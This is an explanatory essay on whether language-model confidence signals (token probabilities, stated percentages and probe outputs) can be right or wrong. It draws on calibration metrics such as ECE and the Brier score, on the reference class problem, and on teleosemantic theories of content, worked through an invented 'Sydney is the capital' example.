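# Whether the internal signals of AI systems can be held to norms of truth and calibration

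## What it would mean for a signal to be wrong

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce quantities that engineers interpret as confidence. Some appear in the text, as when a model answers a question and adds that it is 90% sure. Others are internal, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or a pattern in the network's activity that differs between true and false statements. Developers use these quantities to decide which answers to show. All of them are *signals*, a neutral term for any measurable state or output of an AI system that varies with its input, whether or not it represents anything.

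Whether signals represent anything is a question for philosophers of mind, who have long asked how a physical state, in a brain or elsewhere, can be about something and so be true or false of it. A state's *content* is what it represents as being the case, and its *standard of correctness* is what must hold for it to be right. A confidence signal may have its own standard of correctness, or it may be subject only to the standards that developers and users apply to it. Researchers often write as if the answer were obvious and attribute *credences*, or degrees of belief in propositions, to models. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean this literally, that the existence of such credences is plausible but unproven, and that even if they exist, the usual ways of measuring them may be inaccurate.

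### One answer, three numbers

In an invented case, a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney" (the capital is Canberra). The model gave the word "Sydney" a probability of 0.80. When the user asks how sure it is, it replies "95% sure". A researcher has also trained a probe, a small separate classifier that estimates a property from the network's internal activity. The probe gives the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a 0.35 chance of being true.

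The answer is wrong. Which of the numbers is?

One miss doesn't refute any of the three numbers, because even a forecast of 95% allows for misses. So we can't conclude that 95% is the worst and 0.35 the best just because the statement is false and 0.35 is closest to zero. That ranking also assumes that all three numbers estimate the chance that Sydney is the capital, which is far from clear for 0.80, the probability of a piece of text. If four out of five people who answer this question on the internet write "Sydney", then 0.80 is a very good estimate of how often people give that answer, but not of the chance that it is correct.

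The 0.35 is the output of the probe the researcher built. The network itself contains only the activity that the probe reads. If the figure should have been 0.05, the error may be in the probe rather than the network.

"95% sure" is an English phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes derived meaning, which a thing has through collective arrangements among people, from the underived meaning that thoughts supposedly have without any such arrangement. Its first example of derived meaning is the sign "%". The model's reply therefore has the meaning English speakers give it, regardless of what happened inside the model, and by their conventions it is an overstatement. This leaves open whether anything inside the model is also an overstatement.

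Real models often show disagreements of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token-based confidence on eight classification tasks, using 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. The average question-level correlation between the two was 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 would be none. The largest commercial systems may behave differently. Probes can also disagree with stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the answers that a forecasting model put at 93% were right 70% of the time, and a probe on the same model came closer to the observed frequencies. There is also no agreement on which signal to prefer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some comparisons that favor stated confidence and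 others that favor token probabilities, and shows that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and its output is a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary, for what comes next. As Keeling and Street describe the process, the network first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the token near others with similar uses. A stack of processing blocks then revises these lists, each block working on what the previous one produced, so that the list at the position of "Australia" comes to reflect the words around it. From the last block's output the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, the *logit*, and rescales the logits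 into numbers that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The standard rescaling is the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that "Sydney" and "Canberra" are one token each, that "Canberra" gets 0.15, and that all other tokens share the remaining 0.05. The logit of "Sydney" then exceeds that of "Canberra" by ln(0.80/0.15), about 1.7. Some researchers, Zhang and colleagues among them, compute the softmax over the permitted answers only. With the two cities as the options, the same network in the same state would give "Sydney" 0.84. Even the most mechanical of the three numbers depends a little on the person who reads it off.

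To generate text, software picks one token at random according to the probabilities in the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The reply "95% sure" is generated the same way, so the stated percentage has token probabilities of its own. For example, the model might have printed "95" with probability 0.6 and "90" with probability 0.3. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that the stated figure is not a report of the earlier 0.80. The network state that directly yields the first token of the answer had no causal effect on the confidence the model later stated, and the state that did have an effect arose only after the answer.

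*Activations* are the unlabeled lists of intermediate numbers that a network produces after each block at each position. A probe takes the activations from one place in the network and returns a single number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), linear probes on activations just before the answer accounted for up to 58% of the variance in token-based confidence and up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The two predictions overlapped little.

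A network's activations depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. In *pre-training*, the network predicts the next token across a vast body of text, most of it from the internet, and a loss function penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that came next. With the usual penalty, −ln p, the loss is 0.22 when a passage continues with "Sydney" and 1.90 when it continues with "Canberra". An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats. Each step compares the network's predictions with the text, and nobody checks the text against an atlas.

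*Fine-tuning* turns a base model, which merely continues text, into an assistant by training it further on narrower material, such as example answers to instructions or human ratings of replies. It adjusts the same weights, so it can change all three numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often report higher confidence than base models, and that their token-based probabilities are often close to 1. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.287 in the tuned models and 0.191 in the base models. The correlation between stated and token-based confidence was, if anything, a little higher after tuning (0.172 against 0.118, just short of the usual threshold of significance). Two signals can therefore come to agree better with each other while one of them agrees less well with the facts. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports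 that small instruction-tuned models, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### Carrying information and representing

A percentage carries information about whether an answer is right if it varies with correctness, and not otherwise. This leaves open whether the percentage represents anything.

Fox tracks in fresh snow carry the information that a fox has passed. If a prankster made the prints with a carved stamp, a walker who concludes that a fox came by is mistaken, but the prints are not wrong about anything. Philosophers use Paul Grice's term "natural meaning" for the way tracks indicate a fox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories illustrates it with measles. If Colleen's spots mean measles, she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether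 or not she has it.

Fred Dretske, who did much to turn this idea into a theory, held that a sign indicates a state of affairs only if, given the sign and normal background conditions, the probability of that state of affairs is one. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* retells his doorbell example. As long as only visitors ring doorbells, a ring indicates a visitor. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels begin to ring them, a ring stops indicating a visitor rather than indicating one falsely.

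Neuroscience and machine learning mostly work with a looser relation, statistical dependence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes a permissive concept of representation that requires only this dependence, so that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. On that concept, all three numbers in the Sydney case represent the truth of the answer, provided they tend to be higher for true answers than for false ones. But this concept leaves no room for error. The review gives the example of a person wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so we need something more than information to say that the wearer's visual system misplaces the object.

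Many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports this as a common view, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same condition to neural networks. Usage of the word "information" varies. *Information without Truth* includes a "nonnatural" kind, which can be false, and treats carrying it as the same thing as representing, but it still distinguishes tracks from sentences.

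Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the loose sense of "representation" as a tool for engineers, but they object to arguments that move from evidence for the loose sense to a claim in the strict one. This mistake is easy to make when a probe succeeds. The probe shows that the activations contain information about truth in a form that a simple classifier can use. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, a mapping between internal states and the world does not establish that the model represents the world.

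### The cow at night

The strict notion may be buildable from the loose one. The simplest attempt is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories calls the crude causal theory. Under this theory, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if every R is caused by the presence of an F.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about how to read the internals of neural networks, describes someone who looks out of the window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. The cow has set off an internal state that horses normally set off. Intuitively, the state means *horse* and is mistaken. But cows at night are now among its causes, so by the crude theory it must mean *horse or cow at night*, which is true of the animal in the field. Under this theory, no state could ever be mistaken, because whatever sets it off becomes part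 of its content. Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*.

Defining a state's content by what it correlates with, instead of what causes it, does not help. A state that correlates strongly with horses but is sometimes triggered by cows at night correlates even more strongly with *horse or cow at night*. If the content is whatever correlates best with the state, its apparent errors count as correct.

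The same thing can happen in the Sydney model. Suppose a researcher finds an activation pattern that appears when the text names a country's capital. It appears for Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, but also for Sydney, Toronto and Istanbul. It might be a *capital* pattern that misfires on three cities, or a *best-known city* pattern that has not misfired yet. Testing Canberra and Ankara might rule out one of these descriptions. But whatever the results, there will be some description under which every occurrence of the pattern was correct.

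This worry also matters outside philosophy. Landau and Keren raise it against the hypothesis that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for that hypothesis consists of similarities between the activations of different networks. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that chance correlations between activations and any given property become more numerous as models grow. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

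One proposed solution is to define a state's content as whatever causes it in good conditions, such as daylight and close range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories describes two problems with this. Even in good conditions, the image on the retina causes the state as surely as the horse does. The proposal also doesn't explain why the state should keep the same meaning when conditions are bad. For a language model, it is hard even to say what good conditions would be.

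A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggested instead that the state is mistaken if and only if it leads the observer to bad predictions, such as that a flashlight will show a horse. An observer who thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely may have a state that means *horse or cow at night*. This proposal has merit because it takes into account what the state does as well as what causes it. But it shifts the problem to the prediction, since something must make the prediction about what the flashlight will show. The dialogue itself appeals to purpose, proposing that the state is for detecting horses as the heart is for pumping blood.

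### Four ways to fail a standard

Once we consider purposes, "held to a standard" has at least four meanings, and the Sydney answer can pass under one and fail under another.

In the sense most closely tied to truth, a signal is wrong when its content is false. To judge the 0.80 false, we must know both what it represents and what it is aimed at on that occasion. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, following the philosopher Robert Cummins, illustrates the difference with someone who sees crumpled paper as a cat. The person's mental state is aimed at the paper but has the content *cat*, and the error is the mismatch between the two. If the 0.80 has no content, it cannot be false, even if it serves the user badly.

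A signal can also fail at its function. On the most common account, a thing's function comes from what past selection favoured, and it keeps that function even when it breaks down. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin. A signal that fails at its function can still be correct, just as a stopped clock sometimes shows the right time. Conversely, if pre-training gave the token probabilities the function of predicting text, then a signal that puts 0.80 on "Sydney" may be working at its best even though the resulting sentence is false. One speaker in the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* similarly says that a language model that prints a falsehood may be doing well by the standard that applies to it.

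A signal can also be wrong by missing the developer's target. A company may want its product's percentages to match frequencies, so that 95% of the answers given at "95% sure" are right. This is called *calibration*. A model that misses this target is a defective product even if its percentages represent nothing, just as a wobbly table is. The same speaker gives the example of an image classifier that labels a raccoon a cat, which is an error because people wanted it to pick out cats. For many practical purposes, only the target matters. Keeling and Street observe that an engineer who needs calibrated figures can take them from any signal that supplies them, whether or not it reflects a credence. They also quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and her colleagues that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person.

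Fault is a separate matter. A *norm*, in the sense of a requirement that someone ought to meet and can be blamed for not meeting, applies to agents. The developer who knew that the stated percentages ran high and released the model anyway may have broken such a norm, and so may a user who relied on "95% sure" for something important without checking a map. Whether the model could break one depends on whether it is an agent. Blame also doesn't depend only on calibration, since a developer can miss a calibration target despite taking due care, or meet it and still be at fault for selling the system for a use where one wrong answer in twenty is too many. Defenders of function-based theories accept that functional standards differ from norms of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories explains, they consider the "norms" of function descriptive. These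 norms allow a biologist to call a gland defective, but no claim about what anyone ought to do follows without further premises.

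## What calibration measures, and what one confidence value can get wrong

Most evaluations of a language model's confidence measure calibration, the match between confidence values and frequencies of truth. Written as a formula, the requirement is

P(the claim is true | its value is r) = r, for every r.

To check calibration, an evaluator collects many claims with their confidence values, groups them by value and finds the fraction of each group that is true. Plotting these fractions against the values gives a calibration curve, which is the diagonal if calibration is perfect. Meteorologists have long judged forecasts this way, and in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) the statistician Philip Dawid cited evidence that experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated.

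Signals seldom take exactly the same value twice, so evaluators usually pool neighbouring values into bins, such as everything between 0.7 and 0.8. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between value and frequency, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − c_b|,

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the number of claims in all, f_b is the fraction of the bin's claims that are true, and c_b is the bin's average value.

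The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950 and also comes from weather forecasting, doesn't require bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence value and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

The squares are there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster's actual probability for a claim is p and she reports x. By her own lights she will pay (1 − x)² with probability p and x² with probability 1 − p, so she expects to pay

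p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report x has no effect on p(1 − p), and (x − p)² is smallest when x = p, so reporting the probability she believes gives her a lower expected penalty than any other number. A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*, which also makes it useful for training. The unsquared distance between report and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, a forecaster whose probability is 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

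### Ten claims, two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters assess the same ten claims, seven of which are true. Forecaster A gives all ten a confidence value of 0.7. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to the seven true claims and 0.2 to the three false ones.

A is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the claims it put at 0.7 are true. B is less well calibrated. The claims it put at 0.9 are all true and those at 0.2 are all false, so its values are off by 0.1 and 0.2, and its expected calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13. But B's list separates the true claims from the false ones without a mistake, while A's gives all ten the same value and so is useless for deciding which to believe. B also has a much better Brier score, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.019, against 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for A.

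A standard decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, explains the disagreement:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence value and the fraction of claims given that value that are true, so despite the name, high reliability is bad. Resolution is the average squared difference between those fractions and the overall fraction of true claims, so it is high when the forecaster's values separate true claims from false ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall fraction of true claims. It depends only on the claims, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

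| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.13 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.019 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.019 |

Like reliability, calibration error measures the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies, but it doesn't square them. It does not measure resolution, and it depends on how the forecasts are binned. If an evaluator puts all of B's forecasts into one bin, their average is 0.69, the observed frequency is 0.70, and B's calibration error drops from 0.13 to 0.01 although no forecast has changed.

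A user who has seen B's record can easily correct B's fault by reading 0.9 as 1 and 0.2 as 0. Dawid mentions this kind of correction as a common suggestion for poorly calibrated forecasters. Nobody can repair A's list, because its confidence values don't distinguish one claim from another. A third forecaster might give 0.1 to every true claim and 0.8 to every false one. Its calibration error would be very high, at 0.87, but its resolution would be 0.21, the same as B's.

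Calibration and truth-tracking are different standards, and a signal can meet either one without meeting the other. A model that gets 70% of a test right and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on that test, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A probe whose output reliably differs between true and false statements may be badly calibrated and still be more useful.

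### One wrong answer at 0.80

All of these scores apply to collections of confidence values. They don't settle whether a single value can be wrong, such as the 0.80 that the model in the Sydney example gave to a false answer. There is disagreement about whether that token probability is a degree of confidence in a claim at all, but this section assumes for now that it is.

One miss doesn't refute a confidence value, or any other forecast, that is short of certainty. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Calibration* (1983), makes the same point about a meteorologist who announces a 0.8 chance of rain on a day that turns out dry. Only a forecast of 0 or 1 can fail outright on a single outcome, as a forecast of 1 does when the event doesn't happen.

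Calibration also cannot be applied to a single claim by treating it as a very small collection. The frequency of truths in a set of one is either 0 or 1, so no confidence value between them could be calibrated. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a dispute about violence-risk assessment in which some researchers made a related mistake. They calculated that a card player with a 75% chance of winning a single deal has an "individual" margin of error from 12% to 99%. But the success rate on one deal is either 0% or 100%, so it cannot fall anywhere in that range.

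The 0.80 therefore has to be assessed alongside other cases, and someone has to choose which ones. The same paper describes a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain means. Some said that three meteorologists in ten expect rain, and a woman in Amsterdam thought the figure was about how much rain would fall. According to the survey, meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days like this one. The figure then depends on which days count as similar.

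Suppose a developer looks up the 100 questions about capital cities that the model answered with 0.80 confidence and finds that 80 of the answers are correct. Of the 25 questions about federations, where the capital is often not the largest city, the model got only 10 right. Among its 0.80 answers to questions about Australia, on any subject, 45 out of 50 are correct. The model's answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia belongs to all three groups, so its 0.80 is exactly right judged by the first group, far too high by the second, and a little too low by the third.

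This is the *reference class problem*. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with a woman called Alice. We estimate her chance of dying within the year from the death rate among people like her, but she belongs to many groups with different death rates, and the data do not determine which group to use.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the problem against a popular argument about fairness. Courts and other institutions use algorithms to score people's risk of, for instance, committing a future crime. Many writers hold that if such scores are calibrated within each racial group, a given score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu replies that each person belongs to many groups, and that calibration within one of them doesn't determine the score's value as evidence about that person. Calibration within every group would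 determine this value, but only a perfect predictor achieves that. For any other predictor, we can form a group of only the cases it got wrong. Forecaster A, for example, is calibrated on the ten claims but not on the seven true ones, where the frequency is 1 and A's value is still 0.7.

That group is somewhat unfair, because one has to know the outcomes to assemble it. Dawid's tests of calibration exclude such selections, and a forecaster who doesn't know the outcomes in advance can pass them. But Hu's main point still holds. An evaluator can define groups such as federations, capitals and questions about Australia without looking at the results, and whether 0.80 is well calibrated still depends on which group is used.

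A language model's measured calibration depends on the test distribution, which usually means whichever benchmark a team happens to run. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) counts this dependence among the defects of calibration, along with the fact that a well-calibrated model can still give confidence values that contradict one another.

### Closeness to the truth

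Philosophers who study degrees of belief have proposed several standards that might apply to one confidence value on its own. The simplest is distance from the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), James Joyce argued in 1998 that accuracy is what makes a credence good as a credence. A higher credence is better if the proposition is true, and a lower one is better if it is false. Richard Pettigrew likewise treats accuracy as closeness to the ideal credences of an omniscient person, who gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood.

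Under this standard, the ideal value for "Sydney" is 0, so 0.80 has a squared error of 0.64. If all three numbers were degrees of confidence in the same claim, the stated 95% would have a squared error of 0.90 and the probe's 0.35 would have one of 0.12. Each number is inaccurate to some degree, though none is false. The standard also passes the reference-class test, because we only need to know whether Sydney is the capital.

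Closeness to the truth doesn't measure good judgment. Someone who gives 0.5 to heads on a fair coin will be inaccurate however the coin lands, while a fool who is certain of heads will be perfectly accurate half the time. Van Fraassen distinguishes between a decision being *reasonable* and its being *vindicated*. Whether it is reasonable to spend an evening at the theatre depends on the reviews and the ticket price, and whether the decision is vindicated depends on the performance. Closeness to the truth is a standard of vindication, so the 0.80 scored badly by it but may still have been reasonable.

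Even without knowing the facts, we can sometimes tell that one set of credences is less accurate than another. Suppose a person gives 0.80 to "Sydney is the capital" and 0.30 to its denial. If she lowers both by 0.05, the sum of her squared errors falls from 0.13 to 0.125 if Sydney is the capital, and from 1.13 to 1.125 if it isn't, so her original pair was less accurate either way. A theorem generalises this result to any continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy. Under such a measure, credences that break the rules of probability are less accurate in every possible situation than some set of credences that obeys them. The fault in this example is that the two credences add up to more than 1, which can't be detected from the 0.80 alone.

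There is also some dispute about what closeness to the truth is. In Graham Oddie's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, two people are wrong about the flag of Suriname, which has one star. One is certain that it has two, and the other is split evenly between two and three. Oddie thinks that the first person is nearer the truth, since two is nearer to one than three is. But the Brier score gives the first person the larger penalty, 2 against 1.5. Some defenders of the Brier score have tried to derive it from more basic requirements on accuracy, and others, according to the entry's supplement on measures of accuracy, derive only the wider family of strictly proper rules. The choice among these rules doesn't affect whether 0.80 or 0.35 is the better credence in a single false claim, because all of them give 0.35 the better score.

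### Objective chance

We might instead say that 0.80 is right if there really was an 80% chance. Karl Popper popularized the view that a coin toss has a certain tendency to produce heads, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever swallows it. David Lewis linked such chances to belief with his Principal Principle. In the simple version given in *On Individual Risk*, if you learn only that the chance of an event is 0.6, your credence in it should be 0.6.

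Chance is a natural target for a forecast of tomorrow's weather because the outcome is still open. Facts that are already settled, such as which city is Australia's capital, are usually understood to have a chance of 1 or 0. The chance that Sydney is the capital is 0, so judging confidence in that claim by its closeness to chance is the same as judging it by its closeness to the truth.

In the example, there was a real 80% chance that the software would print "Sydney" before it picked its token, and the token probability of 0.80 matches that chance by construction. It would match equally well if the word were "Paris", so the match is not evidence about Australia.

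Even for open questions, the standard depends on the choice of reference class. A tendency belongs to a kind of event under specified circumstances, and someone has to specify them. *On Individual Risk* considers whether we could avoid this difficulty by adding detail until the frequency settled at a stable value, the "deep" risk. There is little evidence that it would settle. With enough detail about a coin, the thumb and the surrounding air, the probability of heads might go to 0 or 1. If we want to know a man called Sam's risk of dying within a year, each added detail shrinks the group of people who match him, until only Sam is left.

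Dawid wrote in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecast is usually better understood as an estimate of the event itself, coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, than as an estimate of an underlying objective probability. We can then judge a rain forecast by whether it rains, without needing a "true" probability of rain.

### The evidence

A confidence value can be judged by whether it fits the evidence. By this standard, a doctor who gives a patient a 20% chance of recovery is wrong if the tests supported 60%, though the patient's recovery alone would not show that she was wrong. This standard comes closest to what van Fraassen means by reasonableness.

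Philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever singles out one number. The Uniqueness Thesis holds that any body of evidence permits exactly one set of credences, and permissivists deny this. Rudolf Carnap and Harold Jeffreys hoped for a logical probability, an objective number that depends only on a proposition and the information bearing on it, but *On Individual Risk* notes that there seems to be no routine way to calculate one. If the permissivists are right, 0.75 and 0.80 might both be acceptable on the same evidence, and only values outside some range would be mistakes.

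For "Sydney", the harder problem is saying what the evidence is. If it is everything the model trained on, it presumably includes atlases and encyclopedias that name Canberra, and 0.80 is much too high no matter how many careless posts say otherwise. If it is only the fact that four people in five answer "Sydney", 0.80 might even be too low, since a large majority is often right about questions like this. After training, the network has only the weights that the text helped to shape, and it isn't obvious that a document counts as evidence for a system that can't consult it.

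Fixing the evidence doesn't fix the reference class either. The usual way to get from evidence to a number is what philosophers call direct inference. If Alice belongs to group R, and a proportion r of its members have some property, then the probability that Alice has it is r. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* sets out this form of argument. When Alice belongs to two groups, the traditional advice is to use the narrower one, but sometimes neither is narrower. *On Individual Risk* gives the example of estimating the risk that a student called Karl will fail his Statistics exam. We could use Karl's failure rate in his other exams or other students' failure rate in Statistics. Both are defensible estimates, but they will usually differ, and each ignores information that the other contains. Combining them properly is possible in principle but takes advanced mathematics.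 The answer "Sydney" raises the same problem because it belongs both to answers about Australia and to answers about capitals.

### Matching a frequency

The last candidate standard for a degree of belief is calibration itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, an earlier version of the entry on epistemic norms, defines a credence of 0.2 in a proposition as calibrated if one-fifth of the relevantly similar propositions are true. A variant instead uses the frequency of truths that would emerge in the long run if there were more and more such propositions.

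Van Fraassen made the best-known argument of this type. He wanted to show that someone who thinks of probability as frequency can explain why our opinions should obey the probability calculus. In his example, a man in Toronto consults an almanac and puts the chance of rain or snow today at 1/5. The man then looks out at a cold grey December sky and puts the chance of snow at 1/3. Each number matches the frequency in a different reference class, but together they make snow more likely than rain or snow.

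Previous writers had tried to block this with rules for choosing reference classes. Van Fraassen instead argued that it is unreasonable to hold opinions that could not turn out calibrated, however the world went and however many similar cases came along. He then proved that opinions pass this test if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability. In his argument, calibration plays the role that truth plays for ordinary beliefs. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains that the argument rests on the thought that it is good for a person's credences to be calibrated.

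Almost any single number passes the test. A value of 0.80 for "Sydney" passes, and so would 0.05 or 0.99. The 0.80 fails only in combination with other values, for instance if the same person also gives Canberra 0.30 and knows that a country has just one capital. If we demand actual calibration, we again need a reference class, and here nobody claims that there is an objectively correct one. The encyclopedia's account treats the relation of similarity as part of the believer's own state of mind. Van Fraassen recognised the danger of leaving that relation entirely open. Someone who gives rain a probability of 1/6, and then gives the same probability to each of a thousand throws of a die landing on one, will look well calibrated overall, whether or not 1/6 was a good estimate for rain. A thousand easy sums could mask a chatbot's poor record on capital cities in the same way.

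Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), objected that over a short run a calibration score gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose that forecaster B's real probabilities are 0.9 for seven claims and 0.2 for three, and that B considers the claims independent. If B reports these numbers, B should expect a calibration error of about 0.13, because small groups seldom match their expected frequencies. If B reports 0.7 for every claim, the expected error falls to about 0.08, because the claims now form one larger group whose frequency is more predictable. B improves the calibration score by discarding what B knows about which claims are more likely. The expected Brier score would worsen, rising from 0.11 to 0.21.

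*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proves a theorem that raises a different problem over the long run. It concerns a forecaster who predicts rain each day, learns the result before making the next forecast, and has coherent probabilities, meaning that they obey the probability calculus. If an examiner picks out an infinite series of days by any rule that uses only information available the day before, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to her average forecast on those days converging on the actual frequency of rain. This is true of all coherent forecasters, even those who disagree with each other. Seidenfeld concluded that long-run calibration gives no ground for preferring one coherent opinion to another, since each coherent forecaster is already sure of having it.

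Dawid found this result disturbing for the idea of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one knows it, but a coherent forecaster cannot expect to be miscalibrated. If she corrects her 30% to 20% after seeing her record, she is incoherent, because her 30% was supposed to take the record into account. He added that the problem would be harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its makers never thought it infallible and can modify or discard it when its predictions go wrong. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, was less troubled, because no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about an infinite limit, and nobody could actually write down the complete set of probabilities that the theorem presupposes. Dawid had wondered whether some cleverly designed forecaster might be immune to miscalibration.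 Oakes (1985) showed that none is, because the probability of rain could always depend on the forecast, so that it rained on, say, 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%.

*On Individual Risk* makes calibration more informative by also testing it on selected subsets of forecasts. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains every second day, is calibrated overall but fails when we check only the odd days. We can also select days using any information the forecaster had, for example by checking only the Tuesdays that followed two wet days. If a forecaster passes every test of this kind, her individual values are no longer arbitrary, because the forecasts of any two people who use the same information and pass all the tests must converge as the series goes on. Group frequencies then determine what each single forecast should be, at least in the limit and provided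 that some set of forecasts can pass all the tests, which is not guaranteed.

Those values still depend on what information the forecaster may use. In the invented example, if the developer lets a forecaster use only the facts that a question is about a capital city and that the model gave its answer a confidence of 0.80, the calibrated value for "Sydney" is 0.80. It drops to 0.40 if the forecaster may also use the fact that Australia is a federation, and to 0 if she may use an atlas.

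## Teleosemantics: content from what a state was selected to do

To say that 0.80 is too high, an evaluator has to know what the number is about and which cases to check it against, and calibration doesn't settle either. Philosophers who work on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories developed since the 1980s, look for both in the history of the systems involved. On these theories, a state's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and a system usually gets its functions from past selection.

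### From an effect to a content

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals still have hearts. The sound did not help them, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition based on this pattern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories reports as follows: the function of X is Z if and only if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip results in the current and persists because of it, so by Wright's definition the function of the grip is to conduct electricity. Most later accounts exclude such cases by requiring a process of selection, in which some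 variants outlasted or outbred others because of an effect they had.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains representation in terms of functions like these. A system, the *consumer*, responds to a state R with behaviour B, and has the function of achieving an end E. B will bring about E when a condition C holds. The system that produces R then has the function of producing it when C holds, and R represents C.

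His main example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys run into the trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. The eagle call means *eagle* because looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is overhead. Here the producer is one monkey and the consumer is another, but both can be parts of a single animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements. A monkey doesn't have to understand the call before it can interpret it. It interprets the call by acting in a way that suits an eagle's presence, so the theory doesn't explain one state's meaning by appeal to another's.

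Misrepresentation occurs when the state arises without its condition, as when a monkey gives the eagle call because of a fast-moving cloud. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aeroplanes cause the vast majority of these calls. So many false alarms might still be worthwhile, since a wasted glance does less harm than missing an eagle, which may kill a monkey. The call still means *eagle*, because looking up at a cloud never benefited a monkey. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though most die without doing so. The theory thus deals with the disjunction problem, because clouds are among the causes of the call but don't help explain why monkeys kept responding to it.

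A false state can also lead to success by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. Its thirst-quenching system has achieved its end, but Papineau denies that the belief has performed its own function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

### Flies, frog food or small dark things

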